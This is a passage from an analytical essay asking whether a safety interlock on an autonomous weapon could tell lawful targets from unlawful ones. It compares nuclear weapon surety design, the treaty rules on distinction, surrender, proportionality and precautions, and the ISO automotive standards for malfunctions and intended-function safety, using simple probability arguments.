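Sandia's engineers decided that no single device could reach one in a million. They aimed instead for two subsystems that would each fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand, with a separate strong link and a different unique signal for each. A third subsystem adds another factor of a thousand in normal environments, where an accident has not damaged it. The calculation is

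10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ in an accident

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ over a lifetime without one

These multiplications are valid only if the subsystems fail independently. In general, the chance that two subsystems both fail is

P(*F*₁ and *F*₂) = P(*F*₁) × P(*F*₂ | *F*₁)

where the last factor is the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed. Suppose that the accidents severe enough to defeat the first subsystem also defeat the second one time in ten. The combined figure is then one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than Walske's limit, although each subsystem taken alone still meets its target.

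Designers therefore try to make the subsystems fail from different causes. *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (Brewer, 2009) lists ways to do this, such as using different materials and types of energy, physically separating the parts, and assigning the work to different design teams. Giving the two strong links different signals also helps, because if they shared one, a fault that produced it once might open both.

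### Why nobody can test the safety in

*Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) shows why running many trials and counting the failures, the usual way to support a claim about a failure rate, does not work for nuclear surety. About 700 tests without a failure would give only 50% confidence that one subsystem meets its target of one in a thousand, and only for one particular subset of conditions.

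A subsystem that fails on average once in a thousand trials will pass *n* independent trials in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls to one half when *n* is about 693. It therefore takes about 693 failure-free tests to have 50% confidence that a subsystem fails no more often than that, and nearly 3,000 for 95% confidence. Showing directly that a complete weapon meets a one-in-a-million standard would take about 693,000 failure-free tests for 50% confidence and three million for 95%. Wolfgang notes that such tests would use up far more parts than the factories would ever make for the weapons themselves. The same arithmetic applies to any attempt to prove by trials alone that a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians.

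Donnell says it is impossible to "test-in" safety, partly because destructive tests are expensive and suitable facilities do not exist, and partly because no number of tests could cover the uncertainty about what an accident might involve. Engineers would learn little from three thousand fires in a test chamber about a crash that combined fire with crushing and electrical damage.

The one-in-a-billion figure is the conclusion of an engineering argument. Nobody has measured it, so Brewer's slides describe the safety requirements as "asserted". The assertion rests on physical principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. For example, engineers can test whether a material melts at the expected temperature, and argue from there to the behaviour of the whole weapon. A separate department at Sandia, with its own funding and managers, has challenged such arguments since 1968.

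### Accidents that nobody listed

In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana and caught fire. According to Wolfgang, the weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. The designers could have added it to their list of accidents, but the next accident might have involved something else that was not on the list.

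Donnell's design requirements instead call for a weapon that is safe even in accidents nobody has thought of. This is possible because safety depends on only a few parts. In any fire, a material with a low melting point will give way before one with a much higher melting point if both receive the same heat. The strong link stays shut unless it receives the right 24 events in the right order, however the cables are damaged. Spray and Cooper say that the equipment that carries the signal need not behave predictably in a crash, as long as no part of it stores the signal in advance.

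A weapon designer examines the few parts through which dangerous energy would have to pass, just as Ammann had to examine only the few operations that could change his traffic lights. The designer's guarantee is weaker than Ammann's because it depends on how metals and plastics behave as well as on logic. It also covers only "credible" accidents, a word that Cooper admits has no precise mathematical meaning.

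### A person has to send the intent

A better barrier would not have solved the problem that Goldsboro exposed. Donnell writes that an intentional drop and an accidental one create "essentially the same environment". In the notation for interlocks, let *w*₁ be a deliberate release over a target and *w*₂ the break-up of a bomber over North Carolina. A bomb's sensors for acceleration and air pressure may give the same readings in both, so that

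*s*(*w*₁) = *s*(*w*₂)

although the crew wants a detonation only in *w*₁. As with the two soldiers in the camera image, no rule applied to those readings can tell the cases apart.

From the late 1960s, Sandia's designers had a person signal intent to the bomb, instead of trying to infer the crew's intent from the bomb's surroundings. This unique signal is present in *s*(*w*₁) and missing from *s*(*w*₂), so a simple rule can separate them. The Department of Defense says that a human must enter the signal and that it cannot be stored in the weapon. If it were stored there, an accident might release it.

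In a typical modern weapon, sensors still help to open the second strong link. A subsystem sends it a different signal after detecting the expected flight path, such as a ballistic missile's predictable exit from the atmosphere and re-entry. This further protects against a detonation in storage or on the runway, but the designers no longer rely on it to show what the crew wanted. Cooper reports that by the early 1980s the goal had become to have people initiate both signals, an arrangement first used in some form on the Pershing II missile.

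The unique signal passes the three tests for an enforceable condition because its designers could choose it. The designer of a targeting system has no such choice, because lawful targets do not emit a pattern that unlawful ones lack. A person could enter a signal for a conventional target too, but the interlock would then check only that the person had entered it.

### Intent is not authorisation

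A strong link cannot check who sent its unique signal, so the signal does not work like a password from the president. Spray and Cooper state that the pattern is usually fixed and unclassified, whereas a password must be secret. Calling it a "unique authorized signal" is therefore misleading, but official descriptions use similar language. Brewer's 2018 slides refer to "intended, authorized, and unambiguous" stimuli, and the Department of Defense says that only a "deliberate authorized act" should activate the strong links.

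The pattern protects against accidents such as fires because it is unlikely to arise by chance. Publishing it does not change that, so it does not need to be secret.

Other measures, which the Department of Defense calls "use control", protect against people who lack authority. The best known is the permissive action link, a device that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. Missile and bomber crews also need codes from outside, which they receive after the president has authorised an attack. Guards, locked storage and the rule that nobody may work on a nuclear weapon alone add protection.

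The two kinds of device cover different dangers. The strong links must keep a weapon safe if lightning strikes it, even after its crew has entered a valid code. The permissive action link is supposed to stop a crew from using a fully working weapon without permission.

Both devices check something that people have supplied. A permissive action link verifies that somebody entered the right code, which is good evidence of permission as long as the codes have stayed secret. The code is the same whether or not the permission was wise or lawful, so the link cannot check for either.

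### The false alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon afterwards four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, correctly judged that the alarm was false and reported it as such. The usual explanation is that the satellites misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

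If a similar alarm occurred in a country whose weapons had strong links and permissive action links, and its leaders believed it, they would order a retaliatory attack and send the codes. The crews would enter the codes and then the unique signals, intending the weapons to detonate. The codes would be genuine and the signal patterns correct, so the strong links would open. The missiles would then fly their expected paths, even though the alarm was false.

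No safety device on the weapons would have malfunctioned. The devices are meant to prevent unintended detonations, and these would have been intended. The result would not count as an accident under the Walske criteria, since the weapons had received their signals.

Adding another switch to an interlock cannot fill this gap. Whether a reported attack is real depends on events thousands of miles from the weapon, and whether a nuclear reply would be lawful also depends on its targets and its likely effects on civilians. In the nuclear system, people decide both questions. In 1983 the safeguard was Petrov's judgment, and nobody has claimed that officers in his position make a mistake only once in a billion alarms.

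The nuclear precedent therefore provides no example of an interlock that separates lawful attacks from unlawful ones. Nuclear designers never tried to build one.

### How well the approach has worked

The principles were published before the whole stockpile met them. Almost every American weapon of the 1970s needed some alteration to comply, and neither the military nor the laboratories wanted to pay for a general refit. New weapons received the improved devices, while most old ones were left unaltered until they could be replaced. Weaver reports that only half the stockpile had the devices in 1990, citing the Drell report, which a panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell prepared for the House Armed Services Committee. Plummer and Greenwood wrote in 1998 that the oldest weapons still had no unique-signal strong links and that some had no space for them. By December 2012, every type of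 warhead in the arsenal had the enhanced system, according to a table in *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2013), by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Union of Concerned Scientists.

Cost and reliability were two reasons for the delay. Every added switch might fail when a commander wants the weapon to work. In the late 1950s, when Sandia's engineers proposed environmental sensors for missile warheads, the Army objected on these grounds. Engineers call this the "always/never" problem, because the weapon must always work on command and never otherwise. Designers of a drone interlock face the same conflict and can expect the same objection.

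Experts now seem fairly satisfied with detonation safety. Most of the weapons scientists, officials and independent critics at the 2012 workshop were not greatly concerned about the safety of existing warheads. They worried more about security, including unauthorised use, and about cyber attacks on the networks that command nuclear forces. Their confidence is some evidence that the warheads are safe, but outsiders can check the argument behind it only in part because much of the detail remains classified.

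The assumption of independence is the weakest part of that argument. Brewer warned in a 2009 talk that people tend to overestimate how independent their safeguards are. One faulty test procedure can let defects through in several devices at once. A second inspector may look less carefully because the first has already checked the work, and managers who add inspectors may feel free to speed up production. In each case, multiplying the probabilities still gives a reassuringly low risk of failure, but it leaves out a cause of failure that the subsystems share.

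The political scientist Scott Sagan extended this criticism from devices to organisations in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose many parts interact closely and unexpectedly. Sagan argued that extra safeguards can add to this complexity, and that military organisations often fail to learn from near misses because officers have reasons to hide them.

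One of his examples is the bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968. It had been circling there to monitor an American early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from a Soviet attack. If one of its bombs had caused a nuclear explosion close to the base, the radar and the aircraft might have gone silent together, as commanders expected them to in a Soviet attack. Strong links and weak links make such an explosion much less likely. But Walske's limit of one in a million covers only the chance that a weapon detonates in an accident, not how commanders would interpret the detonation.

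## What must be true of a lawful target, and can sensors establish it?

In nuclear systems, people decide whether an attack is lawful. An engineer who wanted an interlock to check this would first need to know what the law requires of a target. The most detailed statement of those requirements is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states. Its basic rule requires the parties to always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Other articles define most of these terms.

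### Which people a party may attack

Combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, apart from medical personnel and chaplains. Armed forces are organised groups under a command that answers to that party. A person is therefore a combatant because they belong to such a group, and a uniform is only evidence that they do. Soldiers generally remain lawful targets even while they sleep or eat.

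Almost everyone else is a civilian, and an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. To make the distinction easier, Article 44 requires combatants to set themselves apart from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. If the nature of the fighting makes this impossible, they must at least carry their weapons openly. But carrying a weapon does not make someone a combatant. A herder, for example, may carry a rifle to protect his animals. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends autonomous weapons against their legal critics, accepts that fighters and civilians in a civil war may look the same and carry the same arms.

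Civilians lose their protection if they take a direct part in hostilities, but only for as long as they do so. The Protocol does not define direct participation. The ICRC published guidance on the question in 2009, and Every Casualty Counts' *Civilians participating in hostilities* summarises three requirements that an act must meet:

- The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or property.
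- It causes this harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.
- It has a "belligerent nexus", which means that its design is to support one party to the conflict against another.

A camera can record some evidence of harm and its causes, but the belligerent nexus depends on what an act is for. Civilians who use necessary and proportionate force to defend themselves against an unlawful attack have not taken part in hostilities, even if they shoot at soldiers. From the air, a man defending his family against soldiers who have come to murder them may look the same as a man who has joined an ambush.

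About forty experts took part in the project behind the guidance, according to Michael Schmitt, a law professor who later criticized it. A common objection is that the one-step requirement protects too many people, such as someone who assembles roadside bombs in a workshop for others to plant. The US Department of Defense takes a wider view of who may be targeted. Its manual includes civilians who "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations, according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024). Two members of Congress called this definition a "global outlier".

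An engineer would have to choose between these definitions before writing any code. Given the same facts, the bomb-maker could be a lawful target under the American definition and a protected civilian under the ICRC's.

### People out of the fight

Under Article 41, an enemy is hors de combat if he is in the other side's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unconscious or so badly hurt or sick that he cannot defend himself. He is protected from attack only while he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A wounded soldier who goes on shooting is therefore still a lawful target.

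The protection also depends on what the attacker can know, because it covers anyone the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* compares an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear screams and look at the men in front of him, with the pilot of a fast aircraft, who can do neither. It concludes that the pilot's legal duty is less demanding.

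The unconscious soldier behind the wall could not defend himself, but the drone attack that killed him may still not have violated Article 41 if nobody in the circumstances could have been expected to realise that he was unconscious.

Parachutists are a simpler case. An attacker may not shoot at someone parachuting from an aircraft in distress, but may shoot at airborne troops. To apply this rule, a weapon that detects a uniformed figure under a parachute would need to determine why he jumped.

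### Recognising surrender

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) examines why a machine might fail to recognise surrender. He is willing to assume that weapons can identify enemy troops in some settings. One method he suggests is to treat every human-sized heat source within half a metre of a firearm's radar reflection as an enemy soldier. But a soldier who has just dropped his rifle at his feet would still fit that description.

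The machine would also have to recognise what people are doing. Gestures of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, and the two sides may not share conventions. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves under the enemy's control. They also intend the enemy to notice this, and they intend to make it so obvious that failing to notice would be unreasonable.

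Soldiers can also pretend to surrender to kill or capture their enemies, which the law prohibits as perfidy. A machine that could not tell a genuine surrender from a false one would be easy to fool. Sparrow sees no reason in principle why a machine could not learn to do all this, since people can, but he expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. Computer vision has improved greatly since he wrote, but a sharper image of raised hands does not show whether the surrender is genuine.

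*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that attackers do not have to read minds, because soldiers who want to surrender must express their intention clearly, for instance by laying down their arms and raising their hands. It claims that machines can reliably recognise such patterns and that some weapons already do. The wording of Article 41 supports this reply. Perfidy is also less of a problem for an interlock than Sparrow's discussion might suggest. An interlock that blocks fire whenever it detects a white flag will spare some soldiers who are only pretending to surrender, but it will not kill anyone unlawfully by doing so. It would put its user at a military disadvantage, because enemies would soon learn to carry white flags. The reply doesn't cover soldiers who surrender in a way nobody programmed, or whose raised hands are hidden by smoke.

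Sparrow also considers having every military unit carry a "surrender beacon", which would resemble the unique signal in a nuclear weapon. He doubts it would entirely succeed, and an unconscious soldier could not switch a beacon on.

The law already uses some signals of this kind. The red cross marks medical units, and three bright orange circles may mark dams and nuclear power stations. But a dam without the circles keeps its protection. An interlock can therefore block an attack when it detects a protective marking, but it cannot treat the absence of one as permission to attack.

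### Buildings, bridges and vehicles

Article 52 defines a military objective in two parts. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Its destruction, capture or neutralisation must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

Sensors can often establish an object's nature, because objects such as tanks have recognisable shapes. Use is harder to establish, and purpose is harder still, since lawyers generally take it to mean intended future use. Suppose an army sends ammunition to the front across a bridge, which makes the bridge a military objective. If the army changes its supply route and has no further plans for the bridge, it becomes a civilian object again. Images taken before and after the change might show the same kind of lorry crossing the bridge.

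A similar change preceded one of the worst American strikes on civilians in recent decades. In the first hours of the 2026 war with Iran, a missile hit a school in the southern city of Minab, reportedly killing more than 150 civilians, most of them children (Human Rights Watch, *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings*, 2026). According to RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*, an initial examination found that Iran's military had once occupied the building but no longer did. The US government had intelligence that the building had become a school, but defence officials said it never reached the strike's planners.

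A camera over the building at the right time might have recorded children arriving. But the missile could have hit a school even with every component working, if that was the building its planners chose.

### Civilian harm and precautions

Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is "excessive" in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The Protocol does not specify how much civilian harm a given advantage can justify, and a sensor pointed at the target cannot fully measure either the harm or the advantage. The advantage of destroying a command post, for example, depends on what both armies plan to do next.

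The expected harm may depend on things the sensor does not detect. In a 2015 Dutch operation in Iraq, air strikes on a car-bomb factory ignited a nearby munitions depot. The explosion killed at least 70 civilians, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*. Even perfect recognition of the factory would not have been enough to predict the explosion.

Article 57 also requires precautions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians. An attack can therefore be unlawful because the attacker had an alternative target several miles away that was safer for civilians.

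### How much doubt is too much?

States do not all accept the same tests. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan have signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it. Many of its rules still bind these states as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. But states disagree about which rules are customary law and what those rules mean.

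One disagreement is about whether to presume that a person or object is civilian when in doubt. When the US Department of Defense first published its Law of War Manual in 2015, it denied that customary law required this presumption. It reversed its position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A commander may still attack despite "some doubt" if the decision is made in good faith and after taking feasible precautions. Speculation isn't enough, so a commander may not attack a man just because he is of military age.

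In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), published by Articles of War, the legal scholars Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts criticise the change. They note that the treaty's drafters deliberately avoided the word "presumed" for people, writing instead that a person of doubtful status shall be "considered" a civilian. They read this as a less formal rule that applies only when doubt arises, whereas the new American presumption seems to apply from the start. They regard its status in customary law as unsettled.

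They also describe how parties to the treaty have interpreted the rule. The United Kingdom applies it only in cases of "substantial doubt". Norway's manual weighs the degree of doubt against the importance of the attack and the consequences of not carrying it out. Neither formula contains a number. To program either one, an engineer would have to decide how likely it must be that a person is a civilian before the interlock blocks an attack. Under the Norwegian approach, that threshold would change from one attack to the next.

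### What a sensor could measure

The table pairs situations that could produce the same measurement, but the target is lawful in only one of them. It assumes that the attack meets every other legal requirement, and it classifies each situation by the facts, whether or not the attacker knows them.

| Legal element | Fact it turns on | What a sensor could measure | Lawful target or attack | Unlawful target or attack |
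|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant or civilian | Membership of armed forces | A man in plain clothes with a rifle | He is a fighter | He is a herder guarding his animals |
| Medical personnel | Assigned duties | A uniform and a sidearm | An infantry officer | A medic whose armband is out of view |
| Direct participation | What the act is for | A man on a roof, talking on a phone as a convoy passes | He is directing mortar fire | He is talking to his brother |
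| Hors de combat through wounds | Ability to defend himself | Body heat and posture behind a wall | A soldier is lying in ambush | A soldier is unconscious |
| Parachutists | Reason for the jump | A uniformed figure under a parachute | A paratrooper | A pilot whose aircraft is in distress |
| Military objective | Contribution and advantage at the time | A bridge with lorries crossing it | The lorries supply the front | Military use has ended and the lorries carry food |
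| Proportionality | Expected civilian harm compared with expected advantage | Ten civilians near a command post | The post is directing a major offensive | The post has handed over most of its work |
| Precautions | What else the attacker could feasibly do | A tank beside a row of houses | The attacker has no safer option | The tank is about to leave, and the attacker can wait |

Most of these elements fail the third test for an enforceable condition, which is that the signals track the relevant fact. Proportionality also fails the first test, because nobody has stated "excessive" as a rule about signals.

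### Why the same readings force an error

Take any row of the table, and write *w*₁ for the lawful situation and *w*₂ for the unlawful one. In the notation used for interlocks,

*C*(*w*₁) = 1, *C*(*w*₂) = 0 and *s*(*w*₁) = *s*(*w*₂)

The interlock's rule *f* depends only on the signals, so it must give the same answer in both situations:

*f*(*s*(*w*₁)) = *f*(*s*(*w*₂))

The central step in the argument is that the interlock permits the unlawful attack in *w*₂ if the answer is 1 and blocks the lawful attack in *w*₁ if the answer is 0.

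Randomness does not help. A device that permits the attack with probability *p* will permit the unlawful attack with probability *p* and block the lawful one with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

Real situations rarely produce exactly the same readings every time, but a similar result holds when readings merely overlap. Let P₁(*r*) be the probability of reading *r* when the target is lawful, and P₀(*r*) its probability when the target is unlawful. Let α be the share of lawful targets that a rule protects by mistake, and β the share of unlawful targets that it lets the weapon attack. Then every rule satisfies

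α + β ≥ Σ min(P₁(*r*), P₀(*r*))

where the sum runs over all possible readings. To see why, consider one reading at a time. If the rule blocks attacks on that reading, it adds P₁(*r*) to α. If it permits them, it adds P₀(*r*) to β. Either way, it adds at least the smaller of the two. The sum measures how far the readings overlap. It is 1 if they contain no information about lawfulness, and 0 if lawful and unlawful targets never produce the same reading.

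### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are illustrative. A district contains 50 fighters, all of them lawful targets, and 950 civilians, none of whom is taking part in hostilities. At any moment, 90% of the fighters and 5% of the civilians are visibly armed. The weapon's camera detects arms perfectly, and its interlock permits an attack on anyone who is visibly armed. On average it will flag

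50 × 0.90 = 45 fighters

950 × 0.05 = 47.5 civilians

The share of flagged people who are lawful targets is

45 / (45 + 47.5) ≈ 48.6%

More than half of the people the interlock allows the weapon to attack are therefore civilians, even though the camera never mistakes a stick for a rifle. A fighter is 18 times as likely as a civilian to be visibly armed, but civilians outnumber fighters by 19 to one.

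The rule protects 10% of the fighters by mistake and exposes 5% of the civilians, so α + β is 15%. The overlap is also 15%, because the smaller probability between fighters and civilians is 5% for "armed" and 10% for "unarmed". No other rule based on the same reading could make α + β smaller.

If the same weapon faced 950 fighters and 50 civilians, it would flag 855 fighters and an average of 2.5 civilians, so 99.7% of those flagged would be lawful targets. This helps explain why *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is most confident about wars between uniformed armies, where it treats telling soldiers from civilians as largely a matter of recognising objects. For civil wars, it recommends that weapons hold fire until a person's behaviour clearly amounts to taking part in hostilities.

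Watching behaviour provides more information. Suppose that ten minutes of video let the rule flag 80% of the armed fighters but only 2% of the armed civilians in the original district. It would then flag 36 fighters and an average of 0.95 civilians, so about 97.4% of the people flagged would be lawful targets. It would fail to flag the other 14 of the 50 fighters.

### Is determinism to blame?

The problem is missing information, so the derivation applies equally to a few lines of code, a neural network and a human operator who receives only the same readings. This makes the word "deterministic" in the argument misleading.

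People often do better because they have more information. An infantryman can shout a warning, look from another angle or ask a villager what happened. The US manual recommends similar steps, including communications that prompt people to react in a revealing way. A machine could take some of these steps too. A drone could circle for ten minutes or broadcast a warning. If the fighter and the herder then behaved differently, the new sensor readings would distinguish them.

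Human control doesn't guarantee against targeting errors either. *“Mistakes” in War*, a study based on the US military's own assessments of civilian casualties, found that such errors were far more common in its counterterrorism campaign than people generally acknowledged.

Better sensors can nearly eliminate the overlap for some rows of the table. A medic's armband may be visible from a different angle, and an unconscious man may be recognizable because he hasn't moved for an hour. Other facts leave no trace near the target. A camera above a bridge cannot record an army's decision to stop using it, although someone who knew of the decision could report it over a data link.

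The derivation also needs a matched pair that could occur where people use the weapon. Sparrow gives anti-submarine warfare as an example of a setting with hardly any civilian objects that a weapon might mistake for its targets. A designer might therefore restrict a weapon to classes of target with a distinctive physical signature.

### What if the law asks only for a reasonable attacker?

So far, *C* has stood for the truth about the target, but the law judges commanders on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains this standard, known as the "Rendulic Rule". It is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered the devastation of northern Norway in 1944 because he feared that Soviet troops would pursue his retreating army. They did not, but an American tribunal acquitted him on that charge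 after the war because the danger had seemed real on the information he had.

This seems to undermine the derivation. Let *A*(*r*) be 1 if a reasonable attacker with information *r* would be entitled to attack, and 0 otherwise. If two situations give the attacker the same information, *A* has the same value in both, whatever the truth about the target. The fighter and the herder then have the same answer, and perhaps an interlock could compute *A*.

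The duty to verify is one obstacle, because Article 57 requires an attacker to do everything feasible to improve the information, not take it as given. The legal answer therefore also depends on what the attacker could have found out. If *o* stands for the available options, the function becomes *A*(*r*, *o*). For example, a drone might have exactly the same image of a man with a rifle on two occasions, but on one of them there is no urgency and a second drone with a better camera is a minute away, so a reasonable attacker would wait. The derivation applies again unless the interlock also receives reliable information about *o*.

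Without this duty, an army could make its attacks lawful by fitting worse cameras. The words "should be recognized" in Article 41 similarly prevent an attacker from escaping responsibility by failing to notice the obvious.

An interlock could carry out some checks itself. The US manual's examples of feasible precautions include comparing a target's location with a no-strike list, which a simple device can do. But the device can check only what someone has put on the list. In Minab, the government had the relevant information, but it did not reach the planners. Whether the planners had done everything feasible depends on how that happened, which a missile's sensors could not detect.

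What is feasible also depends on the time available. In its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, the Pentagon expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If faster attacks leave less time for checks, the law may excuse more mistakes even though the weapons are no better at avoiding them.

The other obstacle to encoding the condition is the word "reasonable". *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* quotes the manual's statement that there is no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". Commanders must honestly believe that the target is a military objective and use professional judgment. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the commander is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. An engineer who combined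 these factors in a formula would have to invent the weights, because the law does not supply them.

None of this proves that *A* is impossible to compute. Lawyers agree about many cases, and a neural network might learn to predict their judgments. But an interlock that relied on such a network would no longer be easy to verify.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* avoids the problem by asking whether the commander was right to launch the weapon. It imagines an enemy headquarters important enough that destroying it would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. Up to ten civilians are inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An autonomous drone would kill the soldiers, but also three to five civilians because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The article concludes that using the drone would be lawful and choosing the bomb would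 be illegal.

A critic might object that the cleaner is the object of an attack, not an incidental casualty, because the drone singles her out and shoots her. The article replies that a drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. In its view, the commander attacks the headquarters, and the cleaner's death is a foreseen side effect. Lawyers may dispute this. If it is right, an attack can be lawful as a whole even though the weapon, working as expected, kills people who were not lawful targets, but the drone still has no interlock that protects them.

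Sparrow distinguishes three standards for how reliably a machine must recognise surrender, which also apply to other protected people. The machine might have to recognise it as well as soldiers actually do, as well as we can reasonably expect them to, or almost perfectly. He doesn't choose between them, but suggests that what is reasonable may determine whom we blame, while the obligation itself is never to attack someone who has surrendered.

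The derivation is stronger against a promise of near-perfection than against a promise that every attack will be reasonable. The argument against the second promise has to rely mainly on the fact that nobody has written a rule for reasonableness that an interlock could apply. Nuclear surety uses the stricter kind of standard, since an accidental detonation counts against Walske's limit even if everyone involved acted reasonably.

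## Which hazards remain when every part works as designed?

A weapon can attack a protected person because something in it broke, or while every part works as designed, as happened with the drone that attacked the unconscious soldier. Car makers faced the same two kinds of hazard when they began to sell vehicles that steer and brake by themselves, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) now has a separate safety standard for each.

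### Two standards for one car

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, deals with malfunctions. As Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which is behaviour that is a failure or is unintended "with respect to its design intent". By this definition, a brake controller malfunctions if its chip overheats or if a programmer mistyped a number. According to Koopman and Widen, this approach implicitly assumes that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

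That assumption is much less reasonable for a car that has to work out from camera images what lies ahead than for a brake pedal, because such a car can cause a crash without any fault. ISO (2022) therefore published a second standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers hazards that arise when a function cannot perceive its surroundings correctly, handles unusual sensor inputs badly or makes unexpected decisions. ISO notes that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard excludes faults, which ISO 26262 covers, and hacking, which a third standard covers.

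A simple equation shows why reliable parts are not enough. Let *M* be the event that something malfunctions during an attack, and *U* the event that the attack is unlawful. Then

P(*U*) = P(*M*) × P(*U* | *M*) + P(not *M*) × P(*U* | not *M*)

Suppose engineers reduce the probability of a malfunction, P(*M*), to one in a billion, but a weapon that works as designed still picks an unlawful target in one attack out of 50. The total probability of striking an unlawful target is then about one in 50, and making the parts more reliable would not change that figure.

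The 2022 edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is still in force. According to ISO's project page, a second edition reached the working-draft stage on July 3, 2026. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. It covers hardware errors, design errors and insufficient outputs of AI components in one document, and it builds on the two older standards without replacing them.

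### Is a wrong label a malfunction?

If a network designed to recognise soldiers labels a farmer as a soldier, the label is unintended, so ISO 26262's definition seems to make it a malfunction. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) took roughly this view in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, five years before ISO 21448 appeared. They traced the wrong outputs of learned components to faults in the network's structure, the learning algorithm or the training data, and concluded that engineers could analyse these failures much as they analyse those of ordinary software.

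ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies could be read as design faults of this kind, but holds that they need different countermeasures. Its definition of intended behaviour also allows for the known limits of the technology, so a developer who knows that a network misses one pedestrian in a thousand can treat those misses as part of how the product works. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), both standards cover components that fall short, but ISO 26262 does not yet cover AI components well enough.

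The argument about interlocks depends little on whether a wrong label counts as a fault or a limitation, because the interlock receives it in the same form as a correct one.

### Two ways for a function to fall short

ISO 21448 divides functional insufficiencies into two types. In an insufficiency of specification, the specification itself contributes to hazardous behaviour, perhaps because it is incomplete. In one of ISO's examples, a car mishandles an uncommon road sign because its specification omits the sign. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a sensor's short range or a processor's slow speed.

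Jackson and Zave's terms help to separate these hazards from malfunctions. A malfunctioning machine does not meet its specification S. With an insufficiency of specification, the machine meets S, but S and the domain knowledge K together do not guarantee the requirement R. With a performance insufficiency, S may be correct, but the available sensors and software can meet it only some of the time.

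Neither type of insufficiency causes harm until certain circumstances arise, which ISO calls a triggering condition. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard on a highway. The performance insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, which is present on every trip, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle.

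People can also create the triggering condition. ISO 21448 covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, and divides it into direct and indirect misuse. Direct misuse helps to cause the hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a highway function in a city and the car misses a stop sign. Indirect misuse leaves the car's behaviour unchanged but makes it harder to control or its results worse, as when a driver falls asleep while supervising an automated car. With a weapon, an officer might send a drone trained on desert tank columns into a town, or a supervisor might approve its targets without looking at them.

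The ISO standard excludes deliberate abuse, which would be a large exclusion for a weapon. For example, if an army used its drones to kill civilians on purpose, that would not count as a functional insufficiency.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
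|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera | Area 1: the car ahead brakes on a dry road |
| Unknown | Area 3: an unforeseen scenario that the car handles dangerously | Area 4: an unforeseen scenario that the car handles safely |

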